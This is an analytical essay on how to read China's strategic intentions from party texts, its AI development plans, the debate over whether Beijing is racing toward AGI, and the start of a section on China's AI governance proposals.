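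Xi often uses the word **"struggle"** (*douzheng*). Kang and his colleagues found that it overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and poor governance, according to a review that accompanies their Sinica Podcast interview. Many foreign readers instead take the word as a sign that he is preparing for conflict.

The phrase **"rise of the East, decline of the West"** has alarmed Washington since Xi began using it in 2021. In *What China Doesn't Want*, the shorter *Foreign Affairs* version of their argument, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) report that the phrase has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They think it describes a trend and that leaders mostly use it to argue for a stronger state at home.

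When Xi talks about the East rising, he often adds immediately that China has "no intention to replace the United States." Foreign commentators have been criticized for usually leaving this out.

They also examined the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that he most often paired it with engagement, cooperation and development. They then closely read 290 speeches that Xi and his foreign ministers gave between 2012 and 2025, and found no statement that China wanted to be a hegemon able to set global rules on its own.

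They conclude that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. They call the aims unambiguous because leaders repeat the same few concerns: borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They call them enduring because Beijing has kept to the list of core interests it had published by September 2011, before Xi took power, and limited because that list has not grown as China has become richer and stronger.

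The claim that Beijing's aims are enduring is too strong even for Taiwan. Kang and colleagues quote a Qing negotiator in 1895 and Mao in 1958, who both insisted that the island was Chinese. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan for more than 80 years, but its position has changed. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the communists would help Korea win independence from Japan, and that the same applied to Taiwan.

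The failure to find hegemonic ambitions in party texts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no Chinese leader would call his own goals hegemonic, whatever they were. In party language "hegemony" is an insult, which Chinese leaders apply to the United States and once applied to the Soviet Union. They have vowed since the 1970s never to seek it.

Other words do express ambition. In his 2017 congress report, the most authoritative kind of text the party produces, Xi set the goal that China would be "a global leader" in national strength and international influence by the middle of the century. The Chinese term, *lingxian*, means being ahead, so it could describe one of several leading countries or the first among them. Either reading is hard to reconcile with the finding that ambitions for global leadership are largely absent.

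Raw counts can also mislead because the newspaper has changed. According to Mercatus Center figures, foreign coverage in *People's Daily* fell after 2013 from more than 14,000 articles a year to fewer than 7,000. A phrase that appeared in one of every thousand such articles would drop from about 14 uses a year to about seven without becoming less important to the party. The China Media Project, which studies party slogans, warns that spreadsheets of keywords have sometimes made congress reports more confusing.

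### The 2026 letters

In the summer of 2026, *International Security* published four letters responding to the article, with a reply by Kang and his colleagues. Doshi wrote one of the letters, so he and Kang, the two main interpreters of party texts, debated each other directly.

In a letter, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones welcomes the challenge to the prevailing view but objects that the data show only what China says it wants. The article concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argues that they at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that leaders may not believe what they want their people to believe. The objection is correct and also applies to Doshi's archive, although instructions to ambassadors are closer to policy than a newspaper is.

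In the letters by Doshi and colleagues, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it criticizes Washington. If Xi tends to name the country when he is being friendly and to say "certain countries" when he is not, the 176 speeches will contain a far larger share of cooperative language than his speeches as a whole.

A count of references to the United States would leave out Xi's address on the party's centenary in July 2021, because he did not name the country. Yet he promised to oppose "hegemonism and power politics", rejected "sanctimonious preaching" from abroad and warned that any foreign force that tried to bully China would crack its head on a wall of steel. Kang and his colleagues cite the speech as evidence of limited aims, and correctly note that Xi did not call for Chinese leadership of the world. But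 they go too far when they write that his only mention of foreign policy was opposition to aggression overseas, because he also promised to push ahead with the Belt and Road Initiative and to build "a human community with a shared future".

Euphemism weakens the finding that Xi's attitude to America is mainly cooperative. It weakens the finding about aims much less, since a leader can be very hostile to the United States because he fears it. Another criticism in the exchange is that China now takes more risks even if its goals are unchanged, but this concerns conduct more than texts.

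### One phrase read both ways

The two methods reach opposite conclusions about the phrase "the rise of the East, the decline of the West", which Xi used in a 2023 speech to new members of the Central Committee. According to the China Leadership Monitor, he told them that Western countries were "increasingly mired in difficulties".

Kang's method starts by counting how often a phrase appears and then reading it in context. This phrase is rare, and Xi uses it while praising China's domestic policies. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, Kang and his colleagues describe an internal speech from 2023, apparently the same one, in which Xi presented China's development as an example for other countries but said they could not import it as a model. The phrase therefore looks like a boast about economic policy.

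A researcher who follows Doshi's method would give even a single use of the phrase a lot of weight, because the general secretary said it in front of the party's senior officials. The researcher then asks what Chinese leaders did when they previously decided that American power was slipping. On Doshi's account, they adopted a more active policy in 2009 and a global one around 2017. Read this way, the phrase looks like a reason for China to act more assertively.

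Both researchers can quote the speech accurately, but they interpret the phrase differently. One treats it as a statement of what Xi wants and finds no goal in it. The other treats it as his judgement of the balance of power, and expects that judgement to determine what he does.

Chinese policy after 2021 partly tests Doshi's version. The China Leadership Monitor finds that, until recently, belief in American decline did not seem to make Chinese policy more aggressive. Officials concluded that time was on their side and that China should avoid provoking a declining power that could still lash out. They concentrated on raising China's prestige and protecting it against American pressure. This is evidence against a simple rule that China pushes harder whenever it thinks America is weaker, but it is consistent with the idea that China is still waiting.

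*Lost in Translation* (Garcia 2026) closely reads a Chinese report on coexistence with the United States. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, published the report on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026. Its central term is "strategic stalemate", which Mao used in 1938 for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side builds up its strength after a defensive phase and before a final counteroffensive. The report describes the present as a "comprehensive" stalemate, deeper than the one reached during the trade war of the late 2010s. Garcia concludes that the report treats better relations as a stage in a longer contest.

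Counting words would not have revealed this, and Chinese readers would certainly recognise Mao's term. But the report does not mention the counteroffensive. Garcia thinks its authors imply it and deliberately leave it unnamed. Alternatively, they may have chosen a prestigious phrase from Mao to tell party readers that China had held its own and was now strong enough to seek stable relations with Washington. The report's title, which promises a "right way" to coexist, fits this second reading at least as well as Garcia's.

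### Whether propaganda ties the party's hands

Some defenders of Kang's approach argue that the peaceful statements matter even if they are insincere. Chinese schools, newspapers and party classes teach that China does not seek hegemony. Pekingnology argues that repeating a message to 1.4 billion people creates a constraint, because openly contradicting it later becomes politically harder. If so, the propaganda would be a costly signal.

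Chinese leaders can drop a well-established message quickly. For almost three years, state media told citizens that strict controls were the only responsible answer to Covid-19. In December 2022 the government abandoned nearly all of those controls within a few weeks, and state media began saying that the virus had become mild. This reversal was easier than most because many people wanted it.

The official picture of America has changed too. *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* (Carothers, 2024) studied 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about the United States from 2004 to 2023. It found that the newspaper promoted three hostile narratives more aggressively from about 2018–19, including one that America is a dangerous hegemon out to harm China. Chinese commentators also discuss adjusting public opinion. One article in The East is Read's *How should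 Beijing shape domestic discourse on the U.S* suggested using a visit by Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, to "recalibrate" public opinion.

Survey experiments give the constraint argument some support. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had first made an explicit threat to use force. Even a dictatorship can therefore lose public approval by not following through on its words. But respondents also approved of vague threats that came to nothing, so leaders can gain approval from tough talk without acting on it. In a separate experiment, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that leaders could reduce public anger at backing down in a crisis by appealing to China's peaceful identity. This suggests that peaceful propaganda makes restraint easier to justify to the public, though that is not enough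 to prevent a war.

A promise of peace would restrain Beijing only if Chinese citizens saw a war as breaking it. When China attacked India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, it called both wars "counterattacks in self-defence". It describes Taiwan as an internal matter, so a war over Taiwan, the one outsiders fear most, would not contradict the official teaching on peace. The propaganda might constrain a government that wanted to annex the Philippine island of Luzon, because Chinese schools teach nothing that would justify it.

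Pekingnology also asks why analysts treat Beijing's hawkish statements as true and its peaceful ones as lies. The question is fair, but the two kinds of statement need not be equally informative, since many ambitious states have denied their ambitions. In a comment published with the essay, a reader points out that imperial Japan presented its expansion as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western rule.

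Hawkish statements are better evidence only when they work against the speaker's interests. A threat that frightens trading partners does so, whereas a fierce speech to soldiers may only be meant to motivate them. By the same reasoning, a moderate statement to party members is more informative than the same statement to foreign diplomats. Xi's remark to officials that China's model was not for export therefore deserves more weight than Le Yucheng's assurance in 2019, and the officers' textbook's language deserves less weight than its critics give it.

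### The 2025 white paper

In May 2025 the Chinese government published *China's National Security in the New Era*. Scobell and He describe it as Beijing's first attempt at the kind of public national security document that Washington produces. To guard against propaganda, they compare texts for foreigners with texts for Chinese officials and find the priorities consistent.

The white paper puts "political security", meaning the rule of the Communist Party, at the core of national security. It says that "the most fundamental thing" is to maintain the party's leadership and the socialist system. It accuses "some countries" of launching tariff, trade, technology and public opinion wars against China, again without naming the United States. It refuses to renounce force over Taiwan but says that China has always striven for peaceful reunification.

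The white paper supports Scobell and He's view that Beijing is inward-looking. They think its regional and global ambitions come mostly from domestic priorities. They also think the leadership is confident about its hold on power in the short term but much more worried about the medium and long term.

The order of priorities is credible because it appears in texts for every audience and matches how the party behaves. But almost every government puts its own survival first, including governments that have tried to conquer their neighbours. The white paper shows what China's leaders would protect if they had to choose, but gives little indication of how much else they want.

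Scobell and He also accept that China's aims may come to differ from those in its current texts. If China gained Taiwan, they expect it would most likely try to dominate the South and East China Seas next, and it might then look farther into the Pacific. They think China's repeated vow never to seek hegemony could change if its situation does. If so, even a sincere statement of limited aims would be a poor guide to what China would want after a large shift in power.

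### The 2026 case for global ambitions

In *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung*, Tsang and Cheung, who study Chinese politics in London, argue that Xi has a global strategy. The interview is about their 2026 book, *China's Global Strategy under Xi Jinping*. They rely mainly on Xi Jinping Thought, the official ideology, and argue that Xi's own ideas influence policy more than the changing balance of power does.

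They think the strategy has two parts. China courts developing countries, which make up most of the United Nations, and uses their support to reshape the international order from within. It also aims to take Taiwan by 2050, preferably by coercing the island into negotiations, which would show that the United States could no longer stop it. The result would be a modern version of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an idealised picture of imperial China as so advanced that other countries looked to it for guidance.

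Tsang and Cheung accept that Xi does not want to replace the United States as global hegemon, partly because that role includes expensive duties such as policing the world. They think he wants pre-eminence without those duties. If they are right, Kang and his colleagues tested for the wrong ambition, because the phrase "no intention to replace the United States" could be sincere without showing that China's aims are limited.

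Some steps in their argument go beyond the texts. Xi's official phrase is "a common destiny for humankind", and *tianxia* is their interpretation of what it implies. They infer a deadline for Taiwan from the official positions that national rejuvenation requires unification and that China will achieve rejuvenation by the middle of the century. That inference is reasonable, but a future leader could declare rejuvenation complete or move the date. They also see no major setbacks for the strategy, although many of China's proposals at the United Nations have had mixed results.

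Jonah Reisboard and Peter Mattis go further in Statecraft & Strategy's *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (2026), rejecting the idea that staying in power explains what the party does. Most protests in China concern housing and other everyday problems. Reisboard and Mattis regard the November 2022 demonstrations against Covid controls, which reached 39 cities, as the last serious political threat from below. They argue that leaders who do not face overthrow every day have time to pursue goals beyond survival, and they find such goals in the party's five-year plans and its talk of national rejuvenation. They add that the party's ambitions have always been global, citing Mao's competition with Stalin to lead world communism.

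Their point about survival is a useful correction to accounts that explain every Chinese policy by fear. Their evidence for global aims is weaker. A plan to lead in biotechnology or robotics shows that China wants to be rich and strong, which a status quo power would also want. Mao's bid to lead world communism also counts against continuity, since his successors gave up exporting revolution. Their conclusion that the party's objectives have no clear limit requires much more evidence than that its leaders have a vision for their country.

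These writers disagree with Scobell and He partly about what would make the party feel secure. Tsang and Cheung agree that keeping Xi and the party in power overrides every other goal. They think global pre-eminence serves that goal because nobody could then challenge the party's system. The party's fears would lead to fairly limited demands if it would feel secure once foreign governments stopped encouraging opposition inside China, but would make it revisionist on a global scale if it would feel secure only when democracies had lost their influence over international rules. The white paper's sentence about maintaining party rule is consistent with both possibilities.

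## China's AI development plans

China's government has published three main plans for AI: one in July 2017, one in August 2025 and the AI passages of the five-year plan that its legislature passed in March 2026. The plans set goals and assign the work to particular ministries, which makes them easier to compare with China's conduct than a speech about hegemony is. Prominent Americans saw the first plan as a bid for dominance, and analysts now disagree about whether the newer ones show that China is racing to build AGI.

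### The three documents

| | 2017 plan | AI Plus (2025) | Five-Year Plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 | Smart devices and AI agents above 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 | No AI target among the 20 main indicators |
| AGI | One research topic, in a phrase of disputed meaning | No mention | "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
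| Military use | A section on sharing AI between civilians and the armed forces | No military section | Faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" |
| Self-reliance | Closing gaps in chips, algorithms and theory | Breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters | "Unconventional measures" for chips and basic software |
| World leadership | "World's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 | Internationally influential open-source projects | A "leading or co-leading position" in more fields |
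| Who carries it out | Ministry of Science and Technology, with companies choosing the technology | National Development and Reform Commission, with ministries and provinces | The whole government, with companies as the main innovators |

**The 2017 plan** came from the State Council, China's cabinet. It called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and reach "world-leading levels" overall by 2030. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is a full translation.

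The planners admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and original theory. They wrote this five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the wish for self-reliance predates those controls. It may still have been partly defensive, because in 2015 the US government had stopped Intel from supplying chips for a leading Chinese supercomputer.

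The military section called for AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons. Elsewhere, the planners expected AI to detect shifts in group mood and so play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. That goal reflects the party's familiar concern with its own survival.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, write that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before officials set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion".

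China has already met the plan's financial target for 2030. Its core AI industry was worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2025, according to *A vision for AI development* (闫, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*. Yet American companies still make the most capable models, so the industry's size is weak evidence of China's rank.

**AI Plus** is the usual name for the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), in CSET's English translation, gives a headline target of 70 per cent penetration by 2027 but does not specify whether the figure refers to people, households or companies. The target covers devices such as phones, cars and watches, so China could make much progress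 towards it as people replace their old phones.

Ministries turn these general aims into narrower ones. A companion plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 model enterprises. In October 2026 the industry ministry added a plan for more than 20,000 software companies to use AI development platforms by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

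**The 15th Five-Year Plan**, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, by the economist Martin Chorzempa's count in the DigiChina forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are fair, because the planners mention AI often but usually as a tool for something else, such as diagnosing patients or balancing the power grid.

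The list of main indicators supports Caixin's reading. Beijing set binding targets for grain, energy, forests and years of schooling, but none for AI. The closest targets, for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year and for digital industries to make up a larger share of GDP, are not binding.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "unconventional measures" in integrated circuits, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, according to EUCLERA's full translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The next section covers AI and does not use the phrase. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) therefore applies this language too broadly when it reports that China will use "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other fields. The emergency that Beijing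 describes is dependence on foreign suppliers, which affects AI mainly through chips and software.

The military chapter is more direct than anything in AI Plus. It calls for intelligent combat forces, the means to counter those of an enemy, and quicker ways to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, but it does not mention AGI.

### The goal for 2030

The best-known phrase in the 2017 plan is "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) still quoted it to show the scale of China's ambitions.

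English versions of China's AI goal differ in strength. 中国经贸聚焦's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), a trade magazine article, uses the phrase "premier global AI innovation center" and adds that China could surpass the United States in the process. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, means main or major. Chinese has no articles, so the Chinese phrase can also mean "a major AI innovation centre of the world", whereas "the" in an English version implies first place.

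Americans in and around government mostly interpreted China's AI plan as a bid for first place. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board, told a Washington conference that China meant to dominate AI industries by 2030. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he later led, told Congress in 2021 that it took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the DigiChina translation of the plan in its series "In Their Own Words". OpenAI has since claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*.

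The plan gives these readers some support. It seeks a "first-mover advantage" and refers to "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". Only a few countries can hold such a position, so the goal is to gain relative to others, which Schweller associates with revisionism.

The goal set out in China's AI development plan falls well short of dominance, which would mean being able to set the terms on which other countries use AI. The plan does not name the United States or propose to deny the technology to anyone, and it invites foreign companies to open research centres in China. A country can host the world's best laboratories without controlling its neighbours, as Germany did in chemistry before 1914. China's neighbours might not find that example reassuring, because Germany invaded several of its own neighbours that year.

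Other governments use similar language. Britain's 2021 AI strategy promised to make the country a "global AI superpower", and this was not widely seen as a threat. Chorzempa points out that the American AI plan of 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is stronger than anything in the three Chinese documents. Anyone who treats China's 2017 goal as proof of greedy motives would have to attribute the same motives to the United States.

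The newest Chinese wording is also milder. The Five-Year Plan aims for a leading or co-leading position in more fields, even though Chinese AI is much stronger than it was in 2017. This is weak evidence that Beijing's stated ambitions do not grow with its power. But the plan sounds more confident than Chinese science officials did five years ago, when they mostly talked of not falling too far behind the United States, as recalled by Meicen Sun, one of the researchers in MIT FutureTech's article.

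### Whether China is racing for AGI

Many people in Washington believe that the United States and China are racing to AGI and that the winner will gain a permanent advantage. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes this belief as the premise of American strategy and warns against relying on it.

A government is racing to AGI only if it wants AGI, thinks AGI is fairly near, believes that getting there first matters a great deal, and gives up other things to get there sooner. Much of the dispute over whether China is racing comes from treating evidence that it wants AGI as evidence that it meets all four conditions.

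The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. It appeared in a list of research topics in the 2017 plan. The DigiChina translators rendered it as "common AI", while *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, uses "general artificial intelligence". The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to the field. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether that is true depends on how one translates the term, which Chinese officials had already been using for nine years.

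Specialists disagree about the 2026 passage as well. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, prefers the reading "general-purpose AI" and notes that the government's work report for the year left the term out. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the term now means AGI, because the next sentence of the plan deals separately with general-purpose large models. Qian's reading is more convincing, since chatbots already existed in 2026 and the drafters would have had little need to explore pathways towards them. But a plan to explore pathways to AGI does not commit the government to reaching it first.

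Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that China was not racing for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The strongest evidence for this view is AI Plus, which runs to ten pages in translation without mentioning AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan also favours wide use over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

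Johnson thinks AGI is central to China's plans and that the sceptics have missed a steady build-up. He traces it from the 2017 research topic, through Xi's 2018 Politburo session on AI and a series of city and provincial AGI programmes, to a second Politburo session in April 2025. In his view, Beijing sees no need to choose between spreading AI and advancing the frontier, because wide use funds research and research gives China control of its own technology.

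That last point is sound, and the Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI, published five months after Johnson's essay, fits it. Other parts of his argument are weaker. He presents AI Plus as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but its targets concern devices and software agents that already exist. He also counts as evidence an industry ministry meeting about "general large models", a term that Qian distinguishes from AGI. He translates Xi as telling the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but elsewhere in the essay he translates the same eight characters as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which sounds much less like a race.

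Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. They build models that need less computing power for each answer, give them away so developers everywhere will build on them, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. Brookings accepts that they are also rushing to build world-class models, and names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions among Chinese company leaders in talking about AGI.

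In September 2026, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for not believing that AGI is important. The article was prompted by the release of two very strong Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These models show that Chinese laboratories have not given up on competing at the frontier. They are much weaker evidence that the Chinese government believes in the importance of AGI, because a company can build an excellent model just to sell it.

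Qian complicates both sides' evidence. Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents is a poor way to find out who is building it. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, whereas American laboratories expect it to come from AI that writes code to build its own successors. Chinese scientists may therefore regard a robot training centre as AGI research when Americans would consider it ordinary industrial policy. Some Chinese organisations also report work that fits the American view of AGI research without describing it in American terms. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai has reported a "self-evolving closed loop" that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither used "recursive self-improvement", the American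 term for AI that improves itself without human help.

### Who in China wants what

A second article by Qian, *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises people to ask what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

The party leadership wants China to control its own technology. At the Politburo's April 2025 session, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China could run without foreign suppliers. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical world, so the leaders have at least heard the case for it. Neither Xi's published remarks nor the plans set a date for AGI or describe it as the way to overtake the United States.

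China's ministries want results they can report. The industry ministry counts factories and software firms, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, worries about growth and jobs. Officials also have a practical reason to favor robots, because China's working-age population is shrinking.

**Local governments** have used the term AGI most freely. Beijing's city government backed an AGI institute in 2020 and issued measures to promote AGI in 2023. Anhui province co-hosted an AGI competition with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who moved there. Johnson sees such programmes as trials for national policy, but they could equally be a way to attract investment with a fashionable word. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes local officials racing to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking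 whether anyone needed them.

**Companies** vary most of all. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has publicly said he wants to create AGI, and his laboratory has pursued three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. His company sells cloud computing, which customers will buy more of if they expect superintelligence. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China should concentrate on practical problems.

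Investors also reward ambition. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value passed $127 billion at times in 2026, though its 2025 revenue was $106 million. A valuation that high relative to revenue gives the company a strong reason to talk about AGI, whatever its engineers believe.

Beijing can overrule these companies when it cares enough. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). But it usually relies on incentives. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, observes that the state does not tell firms which models to build but makes it cheapest for them to do what it wants. DeepSeek's hopes for AGI are therefore not Beijing's policy, though they could quickly become policy if the leadership came to share them.

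### Comparing the words with the resources

If China were racing for AGI, it should be spending heavily on the computing power that American companies think AGI requires. By that measure it is far behind. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, which is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

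State money does not close the gap. The government's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest over many years. Bank lending is larger. Paul Triolo reports in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $510 billion) by the end of 2025, but these loans cover all kinds of technology and the firms must repay them.

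The gap in computing capacity reflects the gap in investment. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, but the American lead is too large to be a counting error.

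Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. As of March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on an index cited by Caixin. In July, an Associated Press article in Fortune (2026) said Kimi K3 appeared to be catching up with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A speaker on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* said the release had shattered the belief that America was extending its lead.

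A hacking test gives a more exact measure of how far China lags. In September Anthropic asked Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, to take control of programs by exploiting flaws in them. It succeeded in 4 per cent of trials, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 per cent. Anthropic had announced Mythos that spring and had since built stronger models, so China was months behind in this skill.

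Part of the explanation is efficiency. Chinese laboratories use designs that activate only a small part of a model for each word, and they store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Another part is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation is probably only a partial factor, since Chinese firms publish real innovations. To the extent that it matters, distillation makes China look closer to leading than it is, because a laboratory that learns from a rival's outputs can follow closely but can't easily pass the rival that way.

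### What export controls do to the comparison

China's low AI spending is weak evidence that it doesn't want to race to AGI, because American export controls limit what it can buy. Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips and much of the machinery to make their own. A Chinese government that wanted to reach AGI first might have much the same computing budget as one that cared only about better factories, if neither could buy enough chips.

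Even unlimited money would not quickly end the chip shortage. Triolo, quoted by Egypt Independent, says that Chinese developers cannot get enough chips from domestic makers either, because American restrictions also limit those makers' output. Schaefer thinks the remaining obstacles are engineering problems that the state can do little to solve faster, which is why the Five-Year Plan focuses on using China's existing computing power more efficiently.

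The controls also shape what Chinese companies say they want. Firms short of chips have good reason to favour small models and robots, and to develop theories of intelligence in which computing power matters less. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) examines an industry that is adapting to its constraints. If the constraints were removed, companies might drop some of these preferences.

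Beijing's decisions are more informative in the one case where it had a choice. President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest but still in great demand. Beijing then restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, and by June 2026 it had not officially cleared them. Sun reports that local subsidies have also cut power bills by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. This rewards independence even where foreign chips would train a better model sooner.

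A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would take every chip it could get. Beijing's hesitation to accept foreign chips is the best available evidence that it was not racing on those terms in mid-2026. This doesn't rule out a longer race, in which China accepts a delay now so that Washington can't cut off its supplies later. China may also be giving up less than it seems, because its companies can rent foreign chips in data centres abroad.

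China appears to meet the three conditions for racing only in part. Several leading companies clearly want AGI, and Beijing is at least interested. But there is little sign that the leadership thinks AGI is near, and the H200 decision suggests that it will not yet put speed before technological independence.

### Why neither strategy reveals the motive

If the sceptics are right that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, either a security-seeking or a greedy China would write a plan very like AI Plus. A security-seeking China would want to offset its shrinking workforce, keep the public content and protect its factories from embargoes. A greedy one would want to become rich enough to outproduce its rivals and to make other countries depend on its technology.

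A plan for hospitals and factories can shift the balance of power, even though some people find it reassuring because it is civilian. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new technologies most widely, and that inventing them first mattered less. If he is right, AI Plus could increase China's relative power more than a secret AGI laboratory would.

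If China is racing to build AGI, its motive could be either greed or security. A greedy China would want AGI in order to dominate. A security-seeking China would also race, perhaps just as hard, because it would see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars, read that Washington wants unchallenged dominance, and fear the consequences of coming second.

What separates a China that races from one that doesn't is mostly its view of the technology:

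| What Beijing believes about AGI | Security-seeking China | Greedy China |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, or not decisive | Spreads existing AI for growth and stability | Spreads existing AI for wealth and influence |
| Near and decisive | Races so as not to fall behind | Races to get ahead |

China's conduct depends on whether its leaders believe AGI is near, and hardly at all on how greedy they are. Evidence that China has begun to race would therefore show that its leaders had changed their minds about AGI, perhaps after seeing what American models could do, not that they had become greedier. Likewise, China's present emphasis on deployment does not prove that its aims are modest, since a greedy government that doubted AGI was near would have the same priorities.

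The military passages do not settle whether China is a status quo or a revisionist power, because any state that expects its enemies to field autonomous weapons will want its own, along with defences against them.

The plans can also worsen the security dilemma. China's planners wrote in 2017 that other major powers were already treating AI as a national strategy and trying to "seize the initiative", and that China had to respond. Americans then cited the Chinese response as a reason to speed up.

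## China's proposals and warnings on governing AI

Since 2023 China has asked other governments to agree on rules for AI, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation to promote them. Chinese officials have also begun to warn that AI could escape human control. The sincerity of these warnings matters to American policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that the United States should slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but can do so only if China does too, and China won't. Many of the people who defended American strategy to him on such grounds first admitted that they were not China experts.

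### Two proposals and an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for American technological dominance. He also used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

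| | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | WAICO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | AI suppliers must obey the laws of the countries they sell to; nobody may use AI to interfere in another state's affairs | Respect for sovereignty is a guiding principle | Members uphold the purposes of the UN Charter |
| UN authority | Governments should discuss an international AI body within the UN | The UN is the main channel, with a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Independent of the UN |
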